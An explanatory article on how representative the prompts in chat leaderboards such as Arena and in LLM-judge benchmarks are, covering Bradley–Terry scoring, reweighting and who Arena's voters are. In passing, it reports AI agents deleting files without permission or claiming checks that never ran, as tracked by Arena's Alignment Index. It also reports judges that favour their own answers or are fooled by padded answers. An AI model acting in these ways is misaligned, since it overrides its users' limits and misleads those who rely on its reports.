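# Representativeness of prompts in chat leaderboards and judge benchmarks

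## How prompts become a ranking

A chat leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI chatbots by how much people like their answers. The best known is Arena, a free website where visitors type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

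A second kind of ranking, the judge benchmark, uses a language model instead of voters. Researchers choose a list of prompts (the text a user types), collect every model's answers, and have another language model, the judge, grade them. The benchmark tests the models that answer and does not test the judge.

Both kinds of ranking need prompts from somewhere. Models have different strengths, so the source of the prompts can affect which model comes first.

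### From a prompt to a vote

Arena calls one comparison a battle. A visitor might ask for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs. This real request appears in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. The site sends the request to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names, and the visitor picks one. The original design, described in *Chatbot Arena* by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and let an undecided visitor keep chatting with the same pair until one seemed better. After the vote, the site shows the names and draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Votes that people cast once they know the names do not count.

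Chiang and colleagues deliberately gave visitors no preset prompts, expecting that free choice would attract people and produce varied requests like those in ordinary use.

The site controls which models it pairs. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it usually selects public models with equal probability, but gives new and leading models extra battles. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

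### From votes to a score

To turn millions of votes into one list, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each model a single number, its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding the same constant to every strength changes nothing. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In the version that LMSYS introduced in December 2023, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Before that, the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates a rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players who improve over the years, but most language models stay the same after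 release, so the Bradley–Terry model ignores the order of the games.

Raw strengths are small numbers, so Arena rescales them to look like chess ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, calls this step "purely cosmetic". On the chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of strength is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, according to Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings*.

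On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the board with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. The seven-point gap is 0.04 units of strength, which the formula converts to a 51% chance that the leader wins a battle between them. Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model, had 1,305 points. It trailed the leader by 222 points, or 1.28 units, which gives the leader a 78% chance of winning. The top two are so close that a modest change in what people ask could reverse their order.

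Arena also publishes a confidence interval for each score and uses these intervals to work out the best and worst rank each model could plausibly hold. The intervals account for random error from the limited number of votes, but not for the possibility that visitors ask the wrong questions for a given reader's purposes. The intervals could be just as narrow if every prompt on the site were about recipes.

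The formula has no term for the prompt, so each model's strength summarizes how it did across whatever requests came in. Some pairs of models battle more often than others, and Arena corrects for this by giving battles between frequent pairs less weight. Arena says this keeps the scores "unbiased" however the site draws the models. That claim is fair as far as the choice of models goes, but the correction doesn't adjust the mix of prompts.

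The site's operators have known for years that the mix of prompts might matter. In late 2023 LMSYS noticed that the March version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies the March version would win about 57 of 100 matchups between them. The March version had been removed from the site at the end of June, so different visitors had judged the two versions at different times. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: visitors' prompts or voting habits might have changed, the March version had never been compared with newer models, or people really did prefer the March version. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. That result favours the third explanation, though the trial was small.

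### Style control

Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as to what it contains. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced an adjustment called style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. The fit estimates how much each of these features helps any model, and estimates each model's strength after accounting for them.

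The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) count as nearly equal, with a value of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a value of 0.33. Length mattered far more than formatting. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

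Li and colleagues cautioned that long answers may also be better answers, for instance when a model works through a problem step by step, and that data from ordinary votes cannot fully separate the effects of length and quality. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena later tried adding emoji and emotional tone to the list of style features. The style-controlled ranking is now the default view of the text board, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, so the win probabilities above apply to answers of similar style. Style control adjusts only for features of the answers, so visitors' prompts enter the calculation in the same proportions as before.

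### Judge benchmarks

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a strong language model could replace the voters. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. One task asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

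A judge can work in two main ways. It can grade each answer alone, say from 1 to 10, or compare it with an answer from a baseline model, which is the same for every candidate. The second method usually produces a win rate, the share of comparisons that the candidate wins.

Three other benchmarks come up throughout this subject. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions from several existing datasets. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts from Arena's own logs. WildBench has 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between real users and a chatbot. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, compared all four:

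| Benchmark | Prompts | Source of the prompts | Average request, in characters | How the judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | Written by researchers | 202 | Grades each answer |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Existing datasets | 165 | Against one baseline |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Arena users | 406 | Against one baseline |
| WildBench | 1,024 | WildChat users | 979 | Grades each answer, and against three baselines |

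The benchmarks differ in content as well as length. Lin and colleagues found that AlpacaEval consists mostly of requests for information, such as the capital of Australia. Coding makes up 6% of its tasks and mathematics 3%, while more than 20 tasks ask for recipes. In WildBench, they used three baselines of varying ability because they thought a single baseline made the results noisy and biased.

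The advantage of fixed prompts is that every model gets the same questions and anyone can repeat the test within hours of a new release. But somebody chose the prompts, and the list is short. In MT-Bench, for example, a single task makes up more than 1% of the total.

The judge is another source of error. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Padding answers with reworded copies of their own lists fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but in September 2026 Arena still reported that language models prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. A better judge would fix such errors but would not change the choice of prompts.

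### What "representative" means

A collection's prompt distribution is the kinds of prompts it contains and the share of each kind. The target distribution is the set of prompts for which someone wants to know which model is better. For a law firm, that might be contract questions in German, and for a government studying the public's use of AI, it might be everything people type into chatbots in a year. A collection is representative only in relation to a specified target, when the two have the same mix of prompts.

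People often use the word "representative" without naming a target. Arena's *FAQ* says that the more visitors vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". More votes do make the scores more reliable by narrowing their confidence intervals, but they make the leaderboard more representative only if the new prompts bring the mix closer to some target. More votes from the same sort of visitor would not do that.

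Diversity is another weak substitute for representativeness, because a collection can contain every kind of request in badly wrong proportions. Chiang and colleagues wrote that their method gathers prompts "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications", and argued that the prompts were varied enough to cover a wide range of uses.

One can also look at a slice of a collection, which is a subset of prompts that share a topic, a language, a level of difficulty or some other feature. Arena's text board carries the heading "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", which suggests that the full ranking is meant to reflect everyday chat. The slice for software and IT services had 3,086,586 votes on 22 November 2026, a third of the total. Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point in that slice and by seven on the full board.

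### Three choices behind every ranking

Discussions of whether a leaderboard is representative tend to conflate three choices: who writes the prompts, which prompts are kept, and how much each one counts.

People decide for themselves whether to visit Arena, what to type and whether to vote, which statisticians call self-selection. Arena describes its visitors as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give the proportions.

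The second, less visible choice is what to discard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter, strengthened in July 2025, that keeps only a limited number of copies of the most frequently repeated prompts. This removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter removes the under 4% of votes in which users try to make a model reveal its identity. Both filters are sensible, but the first changes the mix of prompts. If thousands of people open with the same words, those words become rarer in the data than in actual use. The makers of judge benchmarks discard far more of the prompts they collect.

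Apart from the correction for pairs of models, Arena gives every valid vote the same weight, and it invites people to vote as often as they like. Someone who votes a hundred times therefore has roughly a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once. A judge benchmark usually gives every prompt the same weight, so its makers set the weight of coding, for example, by deciding how many coding prompts to include.

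The mix of prompts can change while the models stay the same, as happened in May 2026. Arena also offers direct chat, in which a visitor talks to one model of their choosing. Since March it had been turning 10% of those sessions into battles, and on 12 May it began to count the votes. Arena noted that these prompts were longer and harder, and more often involved coding and instruction following. Along with the change, it announced corrections for a bias towards the answer on the left and for an advantage of models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies, but neither correction adjusts for the new mix of prompts.

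### Preference as a measure of alignment

These rankings matter for AI safety because researchers treat them as evidence of alignment, which broadly means that an AI system behaves as people want it to. Zheng and colleagues presented their tests as a way to evaluate "alignment with human preference", and Lin and colleagues headed their comparison of the four sets "LLM alignment benchmarks". Such a benchmark measures how often people, or a model standing in for them, preferred one answer to another on the prompts it contains. A high win rate on programming questions is weak evidence about how a model treats a frightened person with a medical question, if few such people appear in the data. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) also found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Arena now uses the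 word "alignment" in a second sense. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they acted as agents, and covers conduct such as deleting files without permission or claiming checks that never took place.

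## Why the mix of prompts can change the order of models

Take two models, A and B, that answer the same prompts. A's overall win rate against B is the average of its win rates on the separate slices, and each slice counts in proportion to its share of the prompts:

overall win rate = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*p*ₖ

Each *s* is a slice's share of the prompts, and each *p* is A's win rate within that slice. The shares add up to 1. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the same sum as an integral over individual prompts, treating each prompt as its own slice.

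Suppose A beats B on 60% of coding prompts and on 45% of all other prompts. If *c* is the share of coding, A's overall win rate is

0.60*c* + 0.45(1 − *c*) = 0.45 + 0.15*c*

The win rate passes 50% only when coding makes up more than a third of the prompts. The last column converts each win rate into points on Arena's scale.

| Share of coding | A's win rate | Leader | A's lead over B, in points |
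|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.8% | B | −30 |
| 30% | 49.5% | B | −3 |
| 57% | 53.6% | A | +25 |

Coding makes up roughly 30% of prompts on Arena and 57% in Arena-Hard. The 5% row represents a public that seldom asks for code. The two models are the same in every row, but the gap between them shifts by about 55 points, almost eight times the gap between the top two models on Arena in November 2026. The win rates in this example are invented, but *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that real rankings on Arena also vary substantially between categories of prompt.

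When prompts shift from one slice to another, a model's overall win rate changes by the share moved times the difference between its win rates on the two slices. In this example, each ten-percentage-point change in the share of coding prompts changes the win rate by 1.5 points. The mix doesn't affect the win rate of a model that does equally well on every slice.

The mix cannot change the order if A wins more than half of the battles in every slice. A's overall win rate is a weighted average of its win rates in the slices, so it is also above 50%. The mix then affects only the size of the lead.

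That guarantee depends on how finely the prompts are divided into slices. A's 60% on coding might be the average of 70% on web pages, which make up two thirds of the coding prompts, and 40% on database queries, which make up the rest. A company that mostly writes database queries should then choose B for coding, even though A leads in the coding slice.

The slices also mustn't overlap, or their shares would add up to more than 1. Arena's categories do overlap. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) analysed only the overall ranking in a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes because one prompt often belongs to several categories. A simple fix is to split the prompts into two groups, such as coding and everything else.

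### From one pair to a whole leaderboard

A leaderboard ranks hundreds of models in a single order, but pooled votes don't always fit one. Suppose three models are compared on three equally common kinds of prompt. From strongest to weakest, the order is A, B, C for coding, B, C, A for writing, and C, A, B for translation. If neighbours in each order differ by two units of strength and the votes for each kind of prompt follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, then in the pooled votes A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 59% of the time. No single set of strengths can reproduce this cycle.

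A computer can still fit a set of scores when none matches the votes exactly. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that the fitted scores are the closest match the formula allows, with each pair's errors weighted by how often voters compared that pair. Model A would therefore come first if most battles were between A and B, but B would come first if most were between B and C.

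Arena's correction for frequent pairs deals with this problem. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fit divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site draws its pair of models, so all pairs have equal influence. In the circular example, the three models would then tie, and a few extra coding prompts would put A on top.

### Why a representative sample is not enough

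Suppose a leaderboard had exactly the right mix of prompts, from exactly the right people. It could still put the less useful model first.

In their October 2026 paper, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao explain why. They give each model a utility between 0 and 1 for every user and task, measuring how useful its answer is to that user, and aim to rank the models by average utility. Voters report only which answer they prefer. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with β × (utility of A − utility of B) in place of the difference in strength. This product is the log-odds gap, and β sets how reliably votes follow usefulness. If each user votes once on each task, a very large sample reveals the average probability of a vote for A but not the average difference in utility, and the two can rank A and B in opposite orders.

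For example, let A be far better on 30% of prompts, with a log-odds gap of +4, and slightly worse on the other 70%, with a gap of −1. The average gap is

0.30 × 4 − 0.70 × 1 = +0.5

so A is more useful on average. But a gap of +4 gives A a 98.2% chance of a vote, and a gap of −1 gives it 26.9%. The expected win rate is

0.30 × 98.2% + 0.70 × 26.9% = 48%

and B comes first. The reason is that a vote has a ceiling. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to the chance of winning, while raising it from 1 to 4 adds only 25 more. A's large advantage on the 30% therefore earns it little more than a modest advantage would have done.

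Whether this counts as an error depends on what the leaderboard is for. Frick and colleagues considered averaging log-odds across prompts but chose to average win rates instead, partly because a model with higher average log-odds does not necessarily win more often. Their choice is right for a leaderboard meant to show which model people will pick more often, but one meant to show which model does more good should follow Aiyer and Shao, who take average utility as their target without arguing that it is the right one.

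Log-odds can also overstate how much more useful one answer is than another. Nearly everyone might prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, which would produce a large gap even if the mistake did no harm. The formula assumes that stronger agreement among voters means the difference matters more, and votes alone cannot test that assumption.

The underlying result comes from an earlier paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025). It proved that when each user gives one comparison, no voting rule can guarantee finding the model with the highest average utility, however many users take part. The proof builds a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special model and nothing from the others. The majority gets nothing from the special model and a very small utility from each of the others. If the minority is the right size, every pair of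 models splits the votes evenly. With β = 4 and a majority utility of 0.01, that size is about 2% of users.

Every vote in this population is a coin flip, so the votes contain no clue as to which model is special. Yet its average utility is about twice that of any other model. The general bound on this ratio is

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which grows roughly in proportion to β. For the Bradley–Terry ranking the guarantee is weaker still. Gölz and colleagues showed that when β is large, the top model's average utility can be about β times lower than that of another model on the list. These are worst cases, built to be as bad as possible, and they don't tell us how far real leaderboards go wrong.

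Haghtalab and colleagues give a more everyday version with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A second population has ten smaller groups with more varied tastes. Both populations produce the same vote between every pair of models, and therefore the same leaderboard, with *a*, *b* and *c* at the top. Those three include everyone's favourite in the varied population, but in the divided one they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

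*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public sample of about 89,000 Arena votes and finds that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning each is matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. The paper attributes this to groups of users with conflicting preferences. That may be right, but the percentage alone doesn't establish it. If one model beats another in 64% of battles, the 36% of votes for the loser cancel an equal number for the winner, so 72% cancel whether the voters belong to opposed camps or are all mildly undecided.

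### How repeated comparisons help

Asking the same person again would separate the two explanations. An undecided person will sometimes choose A and sometimes B, while someone with a firm preference will keep choosing the same model.

Aiyer and Shao study this remedy. They hold the user, the task and the pair of models fixed and collect several independent votes. The number of votes needed depends on the smallest difference in average utility between any two models on the list, which they call the gap. They prove that a number of order log(1/gap) is both necessary and sufficient, so making the gap ten times smaller adds a fixed number of votes instead of multiplying the number by ten.

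The proof uses the fact that if a user picks A with probability *p*, the chance of any particular result in *d* votes is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *d*. So *d* votes from each of many users determine only the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ᵈ. The difference in utility depends on log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is not a polynomial, so Aiyer and Shao could construct two populations that match in all *d* averages but have opposite rankings. The largest difference in utility that can go undetected in such a pair shrinks exponentially as *d* grows, which is where the logarithm in the result comes from.

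The votes also need suitable scoring. The obvious method estimates the utility difference for each user and task, cuts off impossible values, and takes the average. Cutting off values introduces a bias, and the method can need a number of repeats of order 1/gap², which is far more. One of the better methods gives A a score of

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*W*) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*L*)

for *W* wins and *L* losses, where a bracket counts as zero if there were no wins or no losses. Five wins out of five earn 2.28 points, and three out of five earn 0.33. A unanimous result thus counts almost seven times as much as a narrow one. In the example with gaps of +4 and −1, this method still puts B first with four votes per user and task, and correctly puts A first with five.

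Another of their methods chooses the number of repeats at random for each user and task. Most users answer only once or twice and a few answer more often, so the calculation gives extra weight to the longer runs of answers because they are rare. The method needs a constant number of votes per user and task on average, however small the gap.

Arena doesn't collect data of this kind. Aiyer and Shao note that its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and the site draws new models after every vote.

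To see whether this matters on realistic data, they built a test from the public set of 140,000 votes. They grouped the prompts by meaning into 30 clusters and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. They picked five models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used the fits to set how each model's utility varied across clusters. They chose the average utilities themselves, from 0.490 to 0.510 in steps of 0.005, so the correct order was known.

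Next they searched for the mix of clusters that would most mislead a ranking based on single votes. The search could change a cluster's weight by at most a factor of five and had to leave every model's average utility unchanged. They then moved in steps from the real mix to this misleading one. Single votes gave the correct order up to 80% of the way and the wrong order from 90% on. In that range, two of the better methods needed no more than four repeats and a third needed 16, while the obvious method needed 96. Adding users did not help the obvious method, which got the order wrong in all 4,000 simulations with 32 repeats and ten million combinations of user and task.

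The test is reassuring about Arena's actual mix of prompts, with some reservations. The average utilities were artificial, and a model needed only five comparisons in each cluster to qualify, so some of the differences between clusters may be noise. Aiyer and Shao also set β to 1, which capped any model's chance of winning in a cluster at 73% and ruled out stronger disagreements, like the gap of +4 above. Still, the models that changed places were less than one Arena point apart in average log-odds. The coding example moved a pair by 55 points without any hostile search, so the mix of prompts is the more pressing concern for most readers of a leaderboard.

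### Reweighting to a target

If the only problem is the mix, there is a standard correction. Give each vote a weight equal to its slice's share in the target divided by its share in the sample:

weight = target share / sample share

If coding makes up 30% of the sample but 5% of the target, each coding vote gets a weight of 0.17 and every other vote gets 1.36. Coding and other votes then count toward the overall win rate in the target's proportions. In the Bradley–Terry fit, one multiplies each vote's contribution by its weight, as Arena already does in its correction for pairs.

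The correction costs precision, because the result now depends more heavily on some votes than on others. Suppose the votes are independent and equally variable, with variance *v*. A plain average of *m* votes has variance *v*/*m*. A weighted average has variance *v* × (sum of *w*²) / (sum of *w*)². Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted votes that would be just as precise:

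effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

With the weights above, the effective sample size is the number of votes divided by the sum, over all slices, of (target share)² / (sample share). Reweighting coding from 30% to 5% of the votes gives a sum of 0.05²/0.30 + 0.95²/0.70 = 1.298, so 100,000 weighted votes are about as precise as 77,000 unweighted ones.

| Share in sample | Share in target | Weight inside the slice | Weight outside it | Worth kept | Confidence interval widens by |
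|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.17 | 1.36 | 77% | 14% |
| 57% | 5% | 0.09 | 2.21 | 48% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% | 10 | 0.82 | 38% | 63% |

Shrinking a large slice loses fairly little precision, but enlarging a small one loses a lot, because each of its few votes then counts ten times and any chance variation is magnified too. On a site with millions of votes, even a 62% loss may be acceptable. A judge benchmark has much less data. If 57% of its 500 prompts are about coding and the target is 5%, reweighting leaves it with the precision of 238 prompts.

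### What weights cannot repair

Reweighting works only for types of prompts that appear in the sample. If a hospital wants to know which model writes the best discharge letters and no visitor asked for one, the sample share of those prompts is zero. Their weight is then undefined, because the formula divides by that share.

Ranking models reliably on rare kinds of prompt takes many votes overall. Frick and colleagues reported that queries in the database language SQL made up 0.6% of prompts submitted to Arena. They estimated that a stable ranking for SQL would take 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such queries, and therefore around a million votes in all. A ranking for a single task within SQL, such as joining tables, would take even more. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also found wide confidence intervals for most models when it ranked them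 on single categories of prompt.

The other limit of reweighting is that it assumes Arena's visitors who ask about coding have the same kinds of coding questions, and the same taste in answers, as the target's users. In the earlier example, A wins 60% of coding battles. If 57% of the prompts a bank's staff send are about coding, the bank might reweight Arena's votes and expect A to win 53.6% of the time. But if its programmers maintain old software and prefer A only 50% of the time, A's true win rate at the bank is 47.9%, so reweighting picks the wrong winner even though the weights are correct.

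Finer slices help because they could separate old software from new, but each slice then has fewer votes. Slicing by type of voter would be more direct, but this is hard for people outside Arena because, as Moondra and colleagues point out, the public data don't identify voters.

### Why similar prompts overstate precision

The effective sample size above assumes independent votes. If one person pastes ten versions of the same riddle and votes on each, the ten votes mostly repeat the same evidence. In survey statistics, when observations come in groups of *m* with a correlation of *r* within each group, the effective sample size is divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. A thousand votes in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, therefore provide as much information as 1,000 / 2.8, or about 357, independent votes. Treating all thousand as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

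Similarity among prompts is a problem when it comes from how somebody collected or wrote them. If a thousand strangers each ask for a birthday poem because birthday poems are popular, the similarity does no harm, since their requests are a thousand independent draws from what people want.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly prompts cluster by meaning in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, and found clustering in all of them. It then looked more closely at four sets of attacks meant to make a model misbehave. Such sets tend to contain many variants of one trick. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For one set of attacks on a small model, Mamba-2.8B, the estimated success rate was 32% (interval 31% to 32%) when ignoring clusters and 26% (interval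 24% to 28%) when grouping similar prompts.

The estimate moved because Llewellyn and colleagues give every cluster equal weight, however many prompts it contains. This corrects for dependence between prompts, but it also changes what is being estimated, since a trick with fifty variants now counts as much as a trick with two. Equal weighting suits a benchmark whose authors wrote variants as they pleased, but it would suit a log of real requests less well, because the size of a cluster there may reflect how often people need that kind of help.

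Nobody has published a similar estimate for Arena. Its filter limits copies of the most repeated prompts, but reworded prompts are harder to catch. Without knowing which votes came from the same person, outsiders cannot work out how much wider the intervals should be.

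## Who submits arena prompts and what they ask

Reweighting Arena's votes to fit another group of users requires knowing both what the site's visitors ask and who they are. Arena has released a lot of information about their prompts but almost none about the visitors themselves.

### The visitors

By January 2024, the site had collected roughly 240,000 votes from 90,051 users. LMSYS mentioned no requirement for taking part beyond accepting the terms of use. It treated each IP address as one user when it looked for suspicious voting, so the 90,051 may be a count of IP addresses. That would count colleagues in one office as one user and a person who voted at home and at work as two. LMSYS estimated that more than a million people had visited by March 2024, so fewer than one visitor in ten had voted.

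Chatbot Arena's founders expected its users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" eager to try the latest models, and wrote that this might bias the sample. This was a guess, with no survey behind it, but the voting pattern fits it fairly well. The site received one or two thousand votes a day in that period, with spikes whenever LMSYS added new models or updated the leaderboard, and people who don't follow AI news would have had little reason to visit on those days. Students probably used the site too. In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, Li, Chiang and colleagues noticed that the share of difficult prompts rose during the school year, and suspected that homework was the reason. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, describes the users as researchers, engineers and "technically engaged early adopters", but as a caveat about the data, not a measurement.

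LMArena (2026) announced in January that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year. The company then counted over five million monthly users in 150 countries, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*. By the end of June, the site had more than ten million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, Angelopoulos reports in *$100M in eight months*. These votes cover pictures, video and web design as well as text, which is why the text leaderboard is based on only about nine million.

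If a community grows 25-fold in a year, at most 4% of its members at the end were there at the start. The founders' guess from 2024 may still be right, but it was about a small group that newcomers now heavily outnumber. Newcomers can also bring different requests. In August 2025 Google tested an image model on the site under the name nano-banana, and it attracted many people who wanted pictures. Some of them asked for pictures where the site could return only text, and Arena added filters to remove those battles from the vision and text rankings.

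Nobody has published a survey of Arena voters' age, sex, education, job or country, so any precise percentage for these traits is a guess. The figure of 150 countries is not broken down by country. Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to democracy, because it is "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". But elections, unlike Arena, have a register of eligible voters, which makes it possible to check who did not vote.

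Some Arena labels that seem to describe users are based only on their prompts. Arena's Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses 5.5% of all prompts. According to Arena's changelog, these are selected by how much reasoning they need and how specific they are, although LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes them as the hardest prompts "from expert users". The selection would therefore include a difficult exam question pasted in by a student but not a surgeon's request for help planning a holiday.

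Outsiders can also no longer count voters. In the public data from June to August 2024, Caoui could link 106,134 battles to 49,382 anonymous users. The 2025 release identifies only sessions, so one person who came back on ten days cannot be distinguished from ten people.

### How much is in English

Most Arena prompts used to be in English. Up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Critics often describe the prompts as mostly English, heavy on coding and full of puzzles.

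By the summer of 2024 the English share was down to 54.3%, according to Caoui, and in the 2025 release it was 52.5%. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published with that release in July 2025, also reported that English made up slightly more than half of the data, which included over 100 languages. The early figure covers everything since April 2023, and the language detection tools may have changed, so part of the drop could come from differences in method. Either way, nearly half of the recent prompts are in other languages, and a model that writes poor Korean or Portuguese will lose votes.

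Much of the research on prompt topics excludes non-English prompts. Caoui's breakdown by topic covers only English conversations, as does the earlier one in *Arena Explorer* (Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang). If speakers of other languages ask for different things, these studies describe only half of the site's prompts.

### How much is about coding

Estimates for 2025 range from 13% to 30%, even though all three come from overlapping sets of conversations.

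| Who counted | Which prompts | What counts as coding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caoui | English, April–July 2025 | Coding as the main topic | 13.1% |
| LMArena | All languages, late May–July 2025 | Code or programming terms in the prompt or the answers | 25.8% |
| *Who Defines "Best"?* | All languages, April–July 2025 | Programming, software and AI topics | about 30% |

The highest figure comes from *Who Defines "Best"?*, the most detailed study of the release, which contains 135,634 votes on 53 models. Researchers at Yonsei University had GPT-5 mini write a short English description of each prompt's topic, so that prompts would be grouped by purpose rather than wording. They turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the descriptions into 400 groups.

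The researchers tried from 100 to 600 clusters, in steps of 100, and chose 400 as a compromise. More clusters gave more specific topics, but left fewer votes in each and made the models harder to tell apart. GPT-5.2 then sorted the 400 clusters into broader categories, and the researchers corrected the result by hand, adding 10% of the categories themselves and moving 13% of the clusters. This produced 53 middle-sized categories and eight large ones.

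Three of the eight are technical: software development, infrastructure, and data and AI. The last includes questions about which language model to choose, which are hardly coding, so the 30% measures a broader interest in technology. LMArena's figure is also broad, because its rule searches both the prompt and the answers for blocks of code, names of programming languages and commands. Caoui had a language model give each conversation a single topic, which leaves out conversations where code was incidental. The 13% figure is the closest of the three to how often people ask a chatbot to write or fix a program, though it covers only English.

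In 2024 LMSYS used an algorithm to group arena prompts into 600 clusters. The largest held about 1% of the prompts and the rest quickly fell below 0.5%, which LMSYS took as evidence of a diverse collection. The collection was diverse, but the average cluster is only 0.17% of any collection divided into 600. Programming was spread over many clusters. Multi-threading in C and C++ had 0.3% of the prompts, while Python games, basic Python and database queries had 0.2% each. Dozens of clusters this small can add up to a very large topic, so their size is compatible with a heavy tilt towards software.

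The topic breakdown also depends on the embedding model. Tang and colleagues sorted about 52,000 English prompts from mid-2024 and found that the three largest broad topics were programming, creative writing, and puzzles and maths. They then compared two embedding models on a sample of 10,000 prompts. One merged questions about AI into programming, which made that topic very large, while the other kept AI separate and gave a more even spread. Tang and colleagues concluded that the choice between the two models "depends on human preference".

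Among the small clusters, one of the eight largest in creative writing was for parody adventures set in the video game *Genshin Impact*. It seems more likely to reflect a few very active visitors than a wide taste for such stories.

Caoui applied the same labels to both public releases, which makes his figures the best available for judging change:

| Main topic of English conversations | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
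|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Coding | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Maths | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Casual conversation | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Other, including images | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Caoui points out that coding and maths are more common in arena prompts than among ChatGPT's users, so critics are right that the prompts lean technical. But by 2025, almost 60% of the arena's English conversations were requests for information or practical advice.

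### When the labels change

LMArena reported in July 2025 that coding and hard prompts had become much more common, while instruction following, maths and creative writing had declined. Some of these shifts came from changes in how prompts were labelled rather than in what visitors asked.

For most categories, a language model checks each prompt against a list of criteria. A hard prompt is one that meets enough of seven criteria: it is specific, needs specialist knowledge, has several parts, requires problem-solving, calls for some creativity, demands technical accuracy and relates to the real world. This standard isn't very strict. Li and colleagues' examples include a question about the best temperature for a windowless office and one about whether someone saved money by letting a gym discount lapse. In mid-2025, 37.3% of prompts counted as hard. Coding made up 25.8%, instruction following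 21.0%, creative writing 11.7% and maths 6.9%, with some prompts counted in more than one category.

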